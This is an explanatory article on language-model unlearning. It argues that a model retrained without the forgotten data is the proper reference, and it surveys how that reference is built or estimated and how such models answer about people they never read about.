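# The never-trained model as the reference for language model unlearning: what it says about missing people and facts

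## What is the never-trained model, and why is it the standard?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a model that has already learned from it. Requests for removal come from people who invoke the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, from copyright holders, and from developers who discover faulty or malicious records in their own data. The sure way to comply is to discard the model and train a new one without the data. A large language model learns to predict text from trillions of words, so retraining it for every request would cost far too much, and researchers look for ways to alter the existing model instead. They usually compare the altered model with the one that retraining would have produced, which goes through the same training but without the data in question. This is the never-trained model, which papers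 also call the retrained, retain or oracle model.

Suppose one online biography of Ilona Derzsi, an invented Hungarian novelist, says she was born in Budapest. A developer trains a language model on a collection of texts that includes this biography. Derzsi asks the developer to delete the biography, and the developer trains a second model on the rest of the collection. Someone then asks the second model where Derzsi was born.

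The model may answer "Szeged", perhaps with a street name. That is a confabulation, a specific, fluent and false answer given where the model has no evidence. It may answer "Budapest" because the name looks Hungarian and many Hungarian writers come from Budapest. That is a correct guess, a right answer drawn from general patterns rather than from any document that states the fact. Or it may answer "Budapest" because a festival programme in its training data, which the deletion request did not cover, mentions her birthplace. The programme is a supporting document, a training document that states a fact or lets a reader infer it. The guess and the recollection look the same in the output. None of these answers can have come from the biography, because this model was never trained on it.

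### The definition

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers now use the word "unlearning" for too many different things, and it sets out the strict meaning in symbols. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the exact part of D whose influence the developer has to remove. The retain set, R = D \ F, is the rest of the data. Train is the training procedure, which typically starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes its examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. Train(R) is therefore a distribution over models, and any never-trained model that a laboratory builds is one draw from it.

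An unlearning procedure takes F and a model that Train produced from all of D, and returns an unlearned model. The procedure achieves *exact unlearning* if, for every choice of D and F, the models it returns have the same distribution over weights as Train(R). No test on the finished model could then show whether it was produced by unlearning or by training from scratch on R.

Such a strong match is rarely achievable for large models. *Approximate unlearning* requires only that the two distributions be close: Dist(unlearned, never-trained) ≤ τ, for a chosen distance measure and tolerance τ. Yoon and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. It can compare the models' weights, or their behaviour for fixed prompts and a fixed rule for choosing words. The reference is Train(R) whichever measure is used.

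One widely used version has two parameters, ε and δ. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[never-trained model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. In words, no outcome may be much likelier under one model than under the other. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance for outcomes where the ratio alone would be too strict.

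Suppose, for example, that never-trained models answer "Budapest" 20 percent of the time, and set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The unlearned model must then answer "Budapest" between roughly 17.2 and 23.1 percent of the time, so a model that always or never gives that answer fails.

### From counting to language models

In 2015, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* gave the field its name and its standard. They wanted systems to run after a deletion as if the deleted data had never existed. They measured how close a system came by its "completeness", which is how often the unlearned system and a retrained one made the same predictions on test inputs. Matching predictions counted as agreement even when both were wrong.

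Cao and Yang's method suited programs that learn by adding things up. A simple malware detector might estimate how often malicious files contain a certain feature by dividing one count by another. If, say, 40 of 100 malicious files contain the feature and the developer has to forget one of those 40, the estimate becomes 39/99, which is what retraining would give. On a real malware detector called Zozzle, this subtraction took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Of the four systems they tested, three gave the same results as their retrained versions on every test input, and the fourth, a spam filter for social networks, did so on 99.4 percent.

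Language models have no such counts to subtract from. They learn in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. Cao and Yang had already noted that in step-by-step learning generally, if removing an example changes one step, all the later steps may change too. They proposed resuming training from the old end point on the reduced data. This works well when training reaches the same result from any starting point, but that can't be relied on for a neural network with billions of weights.

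Because training involves randomness, retraining can produce many different models. Cao and Yang accepted an unlearned system if it matched any one of them, so a procedure could produce the same highly unusual model every time and still pass. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) fixed this by requiring the models produced by deletion to have the same probability distribution as those produced by retraining. Exact unlearning is still defined this way. The paper also gave an approximate version of the definition.

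Researchers then applied the definition to language models, although almost nobody can check at full scale whether a model meets it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark of invented authors, aimed for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 180 papers and concluded that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for language models, because retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors have no access to proprietary data. They proposed the simpler goal of a model that no longer memorizes the forget set and keeps everything else.

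That goal is hard to apply, because deciding whether "Budapest" is a memory or a guess requires knowing how often a model never trained on the biography would give the same answer, and that model is the missing reference. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) still calls the retrained model the "golden reference point", but it describes (ε, δ) guarantees as impractical for language models and uses substitute measurements.

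### Why researchers compare outputs

Exact unlearning is defined in terms of weights, but nearly every comparison in practice looks at outputs, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output unchanged. More broadly, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that when a model has more weights than its data can determine, the weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on predictions. Two never-trained models from different random starts may have very different weights and still answer nearly every question alike, so a large distance between the weights of an unlearned model and those of one particular never-trained model is little evidence of leftover influence.

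Yu and colleagues define successful unlearning by how closely the unlearned model's predictions match the retrained model's. They average the squared difference between the two models' predictions over a set of test inputs, and count the models as equivalent if the average falls below a chosen tolerance.

Matching weight distributions guarantee matching behaviour on every prompt. Comparing outputs is a weaker test because it covers only the prompts someone tried. This is a practical concern, since Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, brought back information that had apparently been removed from a model. The value of an output comparison therefore depends on its prompts, and the better comparisons also test the model after such changes.

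### The argument for the standard

The never-trained model is the standard because a deletion request, such as Derzsi's request about one biography, asks the developer to remove a document's influence. A document influences an answer if the answer would have been different, or more or less likely, without it. If the never-trained model says "Budapest" one time in five, then an unlearned model that says "Budapest" one time in five shows no trace of the biography in that answer. Requiring the answer to disappear would go further than removing the biography's influence, since the model would sometimes have given that answer anyway.

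The same reasoning also counts against the most common shortcut, scoring a model by how rarely it produces the reference answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so the lowest possible score is not the right one. A model that refuses every question about Derzsi would get a perfect score, even though it would behave quite differently from a model never trained on text about her.

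The never-trained standard can also be stricter than a test of whether the model repeats what it was meant to forget. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by a rival's system, and who later has to remove them. The model could refuse to repeat any of those solutions and still be much better at mathematics because it was trained on them. It would then pass the repetition test but fail the never-trained standard until it also lost the extra skill, which a model never trained on the solutions would lack. Many developers would dislike that result, but it follows if unlearning means removing all of the data's influence.

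Privacy researchers had faced the same question earlier. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the results of a data analysis are almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is included. A parable from that field shows why the guarantee goes no further. Mary smokes, and her insurance premium goes up after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study has harmed her, but it would have reached the same finding without her record, so the harm comes from the conclusion and not from her taking part. The finding may also help her if it persuades her to quit. Protecting Mary from the conclusion would require preventing the researchers from learning anything about smoking.

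Derzsi is in much the same position when a model guesses her birthplace from her name. The model relies on a general pattern, which it can learn without her biography. A stronger promise, that nobody should learn anything about a person from a body of data, is unworkable. Suppose an acquaintance already knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average woman in her country. Publishing the average reveals her height to the acquaintance, even if nobody ever measured her.

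The ε and δ of approximate unlearning come from differential privacy, but the two have different requirements. Differential privacy limits in advance how much any single record can affect the result, while unlearning sets no limit until someone asks for a record's removal. A training procedure that memorized every biography word for word would offer no privacy, but the developer could still delete a biography perfectly by retraining without it. If Train already satisfies differential privacy, the model barely depends on any one record, so leaving the model unchanged counts as approximate unlearning of that record. This guarantee weakens as the number of records to be removed grows, a property known as group privacy. Cao and Yang thought that protecting everyone in advance was too restrictive for services that depend on accurate personal data, and proposed removal on request as a more practical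 alternative.

### The whole pipeline counts

Train covers everything between the raw data and the finished model. For a current language model, that means pretraining on a huge body of text, then several rounds of post-training. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to do things like follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. "The same training without the biography" includes all of these stages.

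The never-trained model's answer about Derzsi's birthplace depends on its post-training. If one developer rewards "I don't know" answers about unfamiliar people and another rewards a confident reply to every question, then with the biography removed, the first developer's never-trained model will tend to abstain (answer "I don't know") and the second's will tend to confabulate. Each is the correct reference for its own pipeline, so the reference answer is undefined until someone specifies the training, including how the post-training data was made. If the developer wrote practice questions from the biography and used them in post-training, those questions must go into the forget set too, or they will remain as supporting documents. If the developer chose its "I don't know" examples by testing which questions the first model could not answer, a faithful rerun has to choose them again.

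The order of the training stages also affects unlearning. Yu and colleagues trained models on the same four datasets, changing only the position of a safety dataset that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and then applied identical unlearning methods to that dataset. Without the safety stage, all four training histories reduce to the same three stages, so all four models have the same never-trained reference. Yet in a Llama model of about one billion weights, the simplest method cut the average log probability of the refusals by 7.9 when the safety stage had come first, and by only 0.2 when it had come last. A method that uses only the forget set may therefore bring one model close to its reference but leave another, trained on the same data, far from it. Yu and colleagues make no such claim about methods that also use the retain set.

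The never-trained model can still give false answers or disclose information, and Yoon and colleagues say plainly that machine unlearning does not guarantee against either. If the biography held the only evidence of Derzsi's birthplace, they would expect invented answers as an ordinary consequence of removing it. If the festival programme remains in the retain set, a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer "Budapest" from it. Critics of the standard object to both results, and a developer may have good reasons to want a model that reveals nothing about Derzsi, whatever its training data contains. Under this definition, that is a rule about the model's output, which the developer has to choose and test separately from deleting the biography.

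## How is a never-trained model built or estimated?

To find out what a language model would answer about Ilona Derzsi if it had never been trained on her biography, someone has to build that never-trained model or estimate how it would behave. Repeating the entire training without the biography is the most faithful method, but it takes the most compute. Other methods repeat part of the training or none of it, which takes less compute but requires more assumptions.

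### Repeating the whole training run

A developer who can afford it deletes the biography from the collection and repeats pretraining and post-training from random weights. The resulting model is an actual draw from Train(R), but it may still differ from the original model for reasons unrelated to Derzsi. Training software processes examples in small groups called batches, and removing one document can move later documents up a place and into different batches. These small differences then affect all the later training steps.

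*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to keep everything else the same. During training, the software logs each batch's examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move in one step) and whether the weights are then updated. It also saves a copy of the model from time to time.

When a deletion request arrives, the developer goes back to the last copy of the model saved before it trained on the first example to be forgotten, and repeats the training from there. The developer replaces each example to be forgotten with dummy text that doesn't count toward the loss, the error score that training reduces. All the other examples keep their original positions, seeds and learning rates. The loss has to be a sum over examples, because an average would give the remaining examples in a batch more weight when one was removed.

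Abdullah X ran each deletion twice, once with the forgotten examples masked but still in the stored data, and once with them removed. On Pythia 2.8B, an open model with about 2.8 billion weights, the deletion covered 1,013 of 20,256 examples. The two runs produced identical weights and identical internal states of the optimizer, the part of the software that decides each update. The results also matched on a smaller Pythia model under four patterns of deletion, and on a small Llama model. Both runs shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have gone unnoticed, but the matching results show that training at this size can be repeated exactly.

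When the software instead closed the gaps by packing the remaining examples into full batches, the smaller Pythia model ended with different weights in all four cases, although it had trained on the same retained examples. The comparison covered only weights, so it is unclear whether any answers would have changed. Neither version is more correct. "The same training without the biography" does not specify how to handle the gaps, so a developer who wants one particular never-trained model has to choose a rule for them.

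These runs all continued training models that other people had already released, though, rather than starting from random weights, so whatever those models had learned in pretraining stayed in them. The method also requires a log started before the request came in, and it often saves little work. If m forgotten examples lie at random places in a run, the developer must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half for one example and 95 percent for twenty. On Pythia 2.8B, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183.

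### Training models in pairs

Researchers who aren't responding to a real deletion request can choose the forget set before training, then train one model with it and one without. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this at a larger scale than most academic groups can afford. They trained each "standard" model on a large body of English web text, and its "perturbed" twin on the same text with extra passages inserted between documents. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The whole project took about 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

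The extra passages include book excerpts, test questions and biographies. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched any of the passages, so that the training data would contain only the copies they inserted. The insertions make up 0.08 percent of the smaller collection. Because the assignment was random, a difference between frequently and rarely inserted passages is very unlikely to come from some passages being easier to predict.

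The invented biographies follow a template with nine attributes, such as nationality, birthplace, university, birthday and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues drew some of these from YAGO, a public database of facts, and picked others, such as names, to suit the nationality. One biography describes Dora Sloan, an American born in Phoenix, Arizona. A standard model has never trained on this biography, but if a prompt says that Sloan is American, the model can assign a higher probability to Phoenix than to Budapest. It has no such clue to the random identifier. The standard model's accuracy therefore measures how much of a biography can be guessed, and it has to be measured separately for each attribute. On a multiple-choice test, this accuracy includes correct answers from random guessing.

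Wei and colleagues use this accuracy as the target for unlearning. Their forget set was half of the biographies they had inserted 256 times. The unlearned model had to score like the standard model on those and like the perturbed model on everything else. None of the three unlearning methods they tried achieved this, and all three also hurt the model's performance on the biographies it was supposed to keep.

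How much the twins differ depends heavily on how often a text is repeated. Wei and colleagues used only the perturbed model's probabilities to try to tell inserted biographies from ones they had left out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best test on the largest model scored 0.57 for biographies inserted once, 0.90 for those inserted 16 times and 1.0 for those inserted 64 times. If Derzsi's biography appeared once in a collection of that size, the original model and the never-trained model might therefore be almost indistinguishable on it. Wei and colleagues caution that simple tests of this kind give only a lower bound on what a model has memorized. They also found that larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions and that text is memorized less when the collection is larger, so the figures do not apply directly to commercial models, which are bigger and train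 on far more text.

A standard Hubble model isn't quite the never-trained model for that unlearning test, because it lacks every inserted passage, while the forget set is only half of the most repeated biographies. The strict reference would have trained on all the other biographies, which use the same template, and might have learned from them how such biographies usually go. The mismatch is probably small, but it could go in either direction. On questions that Wei and colleagues left out of training, the perturbed models mostly scored the same as the standard ones. They did slightly better on PopQA (trivia questions) and worse on WinoGrande (puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to).

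There is also only one standard model for each combination of size and data, so we can't tell from a pair how much of the difference between the two models is due to chance. The models are also only pretrained, so the way they complete a biography doesn't show whether a chat assistant built on them would answer a question about Dora Sloan or abstain.

### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Most unlearning benchmarks avoid pretraining altogether. The experimenter takes a finished model, the base model, and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on a small dataset that includes the forget set. Fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on the same dataset without the forget set gives the reference, a retain-only fine-tune. In symbols, with B for the base model and S for the small dataset,

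full model = FineTune(B, S), reference = FineTune(B, S \ F).

Both models start from the same B, so the comparison is only fair if B contains nothing from F.

TOFU meets this condition by using fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 such authors, for 4,000 pairs in all. The forget set covers 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors and 40, 200 or 400 pairs. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Such a person appears rarely enough in the training data for forgetting to be realistic, whereas it is hard to say what forgetting a former president would mean.

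In a first draft of 50 invented authors, GPT-4 placed most of the births between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A reference model trained on the other authors in such a dataset could answer "1975" for a forgotten author and often be right. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed the birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books, which made the dataset much more varied. GPT-4 still chose names to suit the birthplace, gender and birth year, so the reference can sometimes guess a birthplace from a name, just as a model might guess Derzsi's. A later section reports how often TOFU's reference gives the right answer.

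Fine-tuning also puts the forget set at the very end of training, which is unusual. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of position by inserting their passages only during certain parts of pretraining. Their tests detected no memorization of passages inserted only in the first quarter, but the model memorized passages inserted only in the last quarter more strongly than passages spread over the whole run. A TOFU author is therefore probably easier to memorize than a person who appears midway through pretraining, and the gap between TOFU's full model and its reference is probably wider than the gap unlearning would have to close for a typical deletion request.

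A published reference is also a poor comparison for a model trained by a different recipe. *Unlearning at Scale* fine-tuned a Llama model on TOFU, then replayed the training exactly, leaving out the 400 pairs of the 10 percent forget set. On the forgotten questions, the replayed model scored almost the same as the model trained on everything. Its scores clearly differed from those of the reference that TOFU's users normally download (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸), although neither the replayed model nor the reference was fine-tuned on the 400 pairs. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about the cause, because the two models came from separate training runs and nobody had tested the base model first. One explanation is that the fine-tuning was too light to teach the 400 pairs.

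Real books and people are harder to handle because a capable base model has usually been trained on text about them. If a novel is removed only from the fine-tuning data, the reference model still has everything it learned about the novel in pretraining. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on real text, tried to avoid this problem by using base models that had not been trained on its forget sets. One part uses BBC articles published after August 2023 and starts from Llama 2, which was released before then. The other part starts from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter novels. It uses the novels as the forget set and articles from a fan-written Harry Potter encyclopedia as the retain set.

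To test knowledge of the forget set, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions answerable only from a particular excerpt. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Questions on the forgotten novels | Questions on the forgotten news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 59.4 | 63.9 |
| Reference (retain-only fine-tune) | 28.9 | 33.1 |

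The reference for the novels scores 28.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22.1 to 35.7, even though it never trained on them. ICLM-7B may have learned a good deal about Harry Potter in pretraining. The exclusion covers the novels themselves, but a large collection of web text would normally also contain reviews, plot summaries and quotations. MUSE gives no count of such text. It also doesn't report how ICLM-7B scored before any fine-tuning, which would have been the most direct check.

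But the score could also have other sources. The encyclopedia articles retell much of the same story, and the reference learned a lot from them. It scores 74.5 on questions about the encyclopedia, above the full model's 66.9. Scoring by word overlap also gives credit to wrong answers. For example, the correct answer to a question about what Aunt Petunia tells her son is "There's more in the frying pan." An invented wrong answer, "There's more in the fridge", shares its first four words with the correct one and would score about 73.

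The news articles suggest that these other sources could account for most of the 28.9. Llama 2 cannot have trained on articles written after its release, yet its reference scores 33.1, slightly above the reference for the novels. Retained articles about the same events may have raised its score, and the comparison is loose because the two sets of questions differ. Still, a score near 30 is not in itself a sign that the base model already knew the material. Plain gradient ascent, an unlearning method that runs training in reverse on the forget set, brought both scores down to 0.0, about 30 points below the references, and also left the model unable to answer questions about the retained text.

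A benchmark may have no reference when no clean base model exists. Yoon and colleagues point out that RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge, has no such reference, so its scores measure only whether a model has stopped answering.

### Estimating the answers without retraining

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model that had already trained on them, without retraining it from scratch. Penalizing the model for predicting the text of the novels did not work well. For example, when Harry introduces himself with "My name is", the next word is "Harry". Penalizing that prediction mostly damages the model's ability to handle the phrase "my name is", which has nothing to do with the novels. So they tried to estimate what a model that had never trained on the novels would predict at each point.

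Their idea was to move the model in the wrong direction first. They trained a copy further on the novels, which gave a "reinforced" model that knows them even better. Words whose scores go up in the reinforced model are probably the ones that depend on the novels, so the method lowers those words in the original model. A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely token. If v_base is the list of logits from the original model and v_reinforced the list from the reinforced one, the estimate is

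v_generic = v_base − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_base).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers a token's score only if further training raised it. The number α sets how much the score is lowered. The last step is to fine-tune the original model towards these generic predictions.

The table shows the formula applied to the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are", with invented logits, α = 5 and only three candidate tokens.

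| Next token | v_base | v_reinforced | Rise (after ReLU) | v_generic | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 8 | 10 | 2 | −2 | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| Tom | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5 | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| the | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.7% | 26.9% |

Subtracting five times its rise lowers the logit for "Ron" from 8 to −2. The other two logits don't change, so the probability that "Ron" loses is split between those two tokens. For this sentence, the estimate is that a never-trained model would most likely give the name "Tom".

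That answer depends heavily on α. With α = 1, "Ron" would fall only to 6 and keep 66.5 percent of the probability. The right α is the one that matches the never-trained model, but nobody has that model to compare with. The formula also fails if the original model has learned the novels so well that further training doesn't raise "Ron", because α then multiplies zero. Eldan and Russinovich's second technique helps here. They replace names from the novels with ordinary ones and record what the model predicts for the altered text.

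MUSE allows a rough check because it has references to compare the estimate with. Lee and colleagues tested a simplified version that leaves out the ReLU and adjusts the probabilities directly while the model is writing. On the novels it removed much too little, scoring 55.7 when the reference scored 28.9 and the full model 59.4. On the news articles it removed too much, scoring 21.2 when the reference scored 33.1. This test doesn't cover the original version, but Maini and colleagues cite separate work that found it also left information about Harry Potter in the model.

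### Why the forget set is not enough

The estimate has a deeper problem than the choice of α. Its inputs are the trained model and the novels, and neither clearly shows what else was in the training data. A never-trained model would very likely still answer "Ron" if only the novels were removed and thousands of film reviews remained, but not if the novels were the only source. The novels are the same in both cases, and the formula lowers the score of "Ron" in both.

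Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, formalize this difficulty as a theorem about any unlearning procedure that receives only the trained model and the forget set. One of their examples is a learner that takes points on a line, some of them labelled positive, and returns the leftmost positive point. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9, and another at 3, 8 and 9. Training returns 3 for both. If the point at 3 is then removed, retraining returns 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The unlearning procedure receives the same model, the number 3, and the same request to remove 3 in both cases, so it cannot match retraining in both.

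The general result concerns N datasets that all contain the forget set and all produce the same trained model. Retraining without the forget set gives N different models, at least a distance Δ apart. Radić and colleagues write ε for the largest gap that the procedure allows between its output and the retrained model, measured by a quantity called Rényi divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A procedure could make ε small by returning the same random noise every time. To rule that out, they require it to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to remove. Let u be the permitted chance that it moves a model by more than some distance r, where r is less than Δ/2. If retraining involves no randomness, then

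ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) · log(1 − u) and ε ≥ (1/γ) · log((N − 1)/N) − log u,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the version of the divergence.

In the proof, the trained model and the forget set are the same for all N datasets, so the procedure has the same output distribution for all of them. The N retrained models lie in N separate regions, and matching each one well would require the procedure to put most of its probability in each region. The total probability is only 1, so at least some of the matches must be poor. For example, with N = 2 and γ = 1/2, ε must be at least 3.2 if the procedure is allowed to fail 1 percent of the time, and at least 7.8 if it is allowed to fail only 0.01 percent of the time.

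The gap can be much larger for standard methods. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws the widest possible boundary between two groups of points. For one common form of it, Radić and colleagues build pairs of datasets whose retrained models are arbitrarily far apart after a single example is removed, so no finite ε holds for every dataset and every request.

A procedure can avoid the theorem's conclusion if the trained model stores enough information about the rest of the data to distinguish the cases. At the extreme, the model could contain a full copy of its training data, from which anyone could retrain. Radić and colleagues calculate the storage needed for the leftmost-point learner. Ordinary training keeps log(K/n) bits of information about the data, where n is the number of examples and K is the number of possible positions. Handling any request to remove up to m examples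 requires storing on the order of m times as much. For example, if ordinary training keeps 10 bits, handling the removal of any 100 examples requires roughly 1,000 bits.

Radić and colleagues prove nothing specific to language models, and they say that their bounds have yet to be applied to current architectures. A language model has billions of weights and is known to memorize some of its training text, so it might happen to store the information needed for a given unlearning request. The theorem rules out a general method that works for every learner and every request, but it does not rule out methods that succeed on easy requests or use a substitute for the retain set. In Derzsi's case, analyzing the biography alone cannot reveal whether the festival programme is in the retain set.

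## What does it say about someone it has never read about?

If the festival programme is also missing from the retain set, and no other document there mentions Ilona Derzsi, the never-trained model's only clues are her name and the wording of the question. It may still answer "Szeged", or it may answer "I don't know". Pretraining makes a specific answer likely, and post-training can strengthen that tendency or teach the model to abstain instead.

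### Why there is an answer at all

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to give more probability to the token that comes next in each text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. No text in the retain set continues "Ilona Derzsi was born in", so the model has to base its prediction on similar sentences about other people. Nearly all of those continue with a place, because people rarely write a sentence just to report that they don't know where someone was born.

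Suppose, with invented figures, that such sentences about people with Hungarian names continue with "Budapest" 20 percent of the time, another place 79 percent of the time, and a statement that the birthplace is unknown 1 percent of the time. A model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce these proportions. If it picks words at random according to its probabilities, it names a specific place 99 percent of the time, and for someone born in Budapest that place is usually wrong. If it always picks the most likely continuation, it answers "Budapest" every time. Either way, the model's uncertainty is in the spread of its probabilities, so a reader who sees only the answer "Szeged" can't tell that it was one of hundreds of possibilities.

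Real base models behave much like this. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put factual questions to PaLM 2-S, a Google model without chat training, after showing it four solved examples. When they asked where Benedict is located, the model's answers included "Louisiana", "New Mexico", "Washington" and "Texas", while the correct answer was Hubbard County. For the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist, its answers included "Film director" and "Actor". These wrong answers all fit the type of question, with a state given for a location and an occupation for a person. PaLM 2-S may have trained on some text about Benedict and McGrew, so it isn't strictly a never-trained model for them.

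Chat assistants have made the same kind of error. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times in May 2025 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three assistants for the title of his 2001 dissertation. A Llama model answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and dated it to 2007. The other two gave different titles and years, and none of the three got either right. These assistants may have trained on documents that state the answers and failed to recall them. But a confabulation about Derzsi would probably look similar, with the right format and a plausible topic.

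### Facts that appear once or never

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will make such errors even if every statement in its training data is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the resulting judge often confuses true and false statements, the model must also be giving a good deal of probability to false ones. In symbols,

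err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_judge is the judge's error rate on a set of statements, half of them true and half false. V and E are the sets of true and false statements. If the data contains no clue to a group of birthdays, judging them is close to guessing, so err_judge can approach 0.5 and the bound can approach 1. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small.

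The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that fall among the statements above the probability threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the two shares differed, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all those statements up or down. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid errors, but it would be badly calibrated and predict text poorly.

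For facts with no pattern at all, the argument gives an actual rate. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala. Suppose each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, and the training data contains N examples of questions with answers. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

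err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. As an illustration, take 100 million birthday examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration. The bound is then 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18 percent.

The singletons are used to estimate how much is missing from the training data, not to show that models get facts wrong when they have trained on them only once. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday examples each contain the only mention of a birthday, about a fifth of future questions will be about birthdays that aren't in the data at all. Even a model that had memorized every birthday in its training data would have to guess those.

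Deleting Derzsi's only biography moves her birthday from the facts seen once to the facts never seen. The theorem gives an average over many questions, so it can't predict how often the model will answer a question about her. It also assumes that there are no clues to the answer. That assumption fits a birthday, or the random identifiers in Hubble's biographies, better than a birthplace, which her name makes easier to guess. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the work "entirely theoretical".

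The theorem does allow for abstention. In its simplified world, the training text sometimes contains "I don't know" as the answer to a question, and a model that matched the text would give that answer equally often. A base model should therefore abstain about Derzsi roughly as often as such answers appear in similar places in its training text. In ordinary biographical prose, they are probably very rare.

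### Why grading favours a guess

Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20 percent chance of being right about Derzsi's birthplace, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a blind guess at her birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

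"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.5, an error loses one point. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t.

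This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't measure how much benchmark scores influence any particular developer's training. But if a developer rewards guessing, deleting a biography doesn't remove the model's tendency to answer.

### How the pipeline decides

An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how much this habit depends on the fine-tuning data. They sorted factual questions by whether PaLM 2-S could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on a set in which half the questions were ones it never got right. One version of the set gave the correct answers to those questions, and the other gave "I don't know" as the answer to each. They then tested both models on the same questions, which had been left out of the fine-tuning. The table gives the results when training stopped at its best point. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

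| Training answer for unknown facts | Test questions answered | Right, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 100% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The models started from the same weights and trained on the same questions, yet one answered everything and the other abstained on about two questions in five. Abstaining reduced the number of correct answers, but it reduced the number of wrong answers by far more. A never-trained model's responses could vary just as much with the data used after pretraining, even though none of that data mentions Derzsi.

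Developers of chat models do include such data. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) quotes Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which says that training examples that encourage refusals improve factual accuracy. A model trained this way may decline to answer when asked about Derzsi, while its base model would probably name a town.

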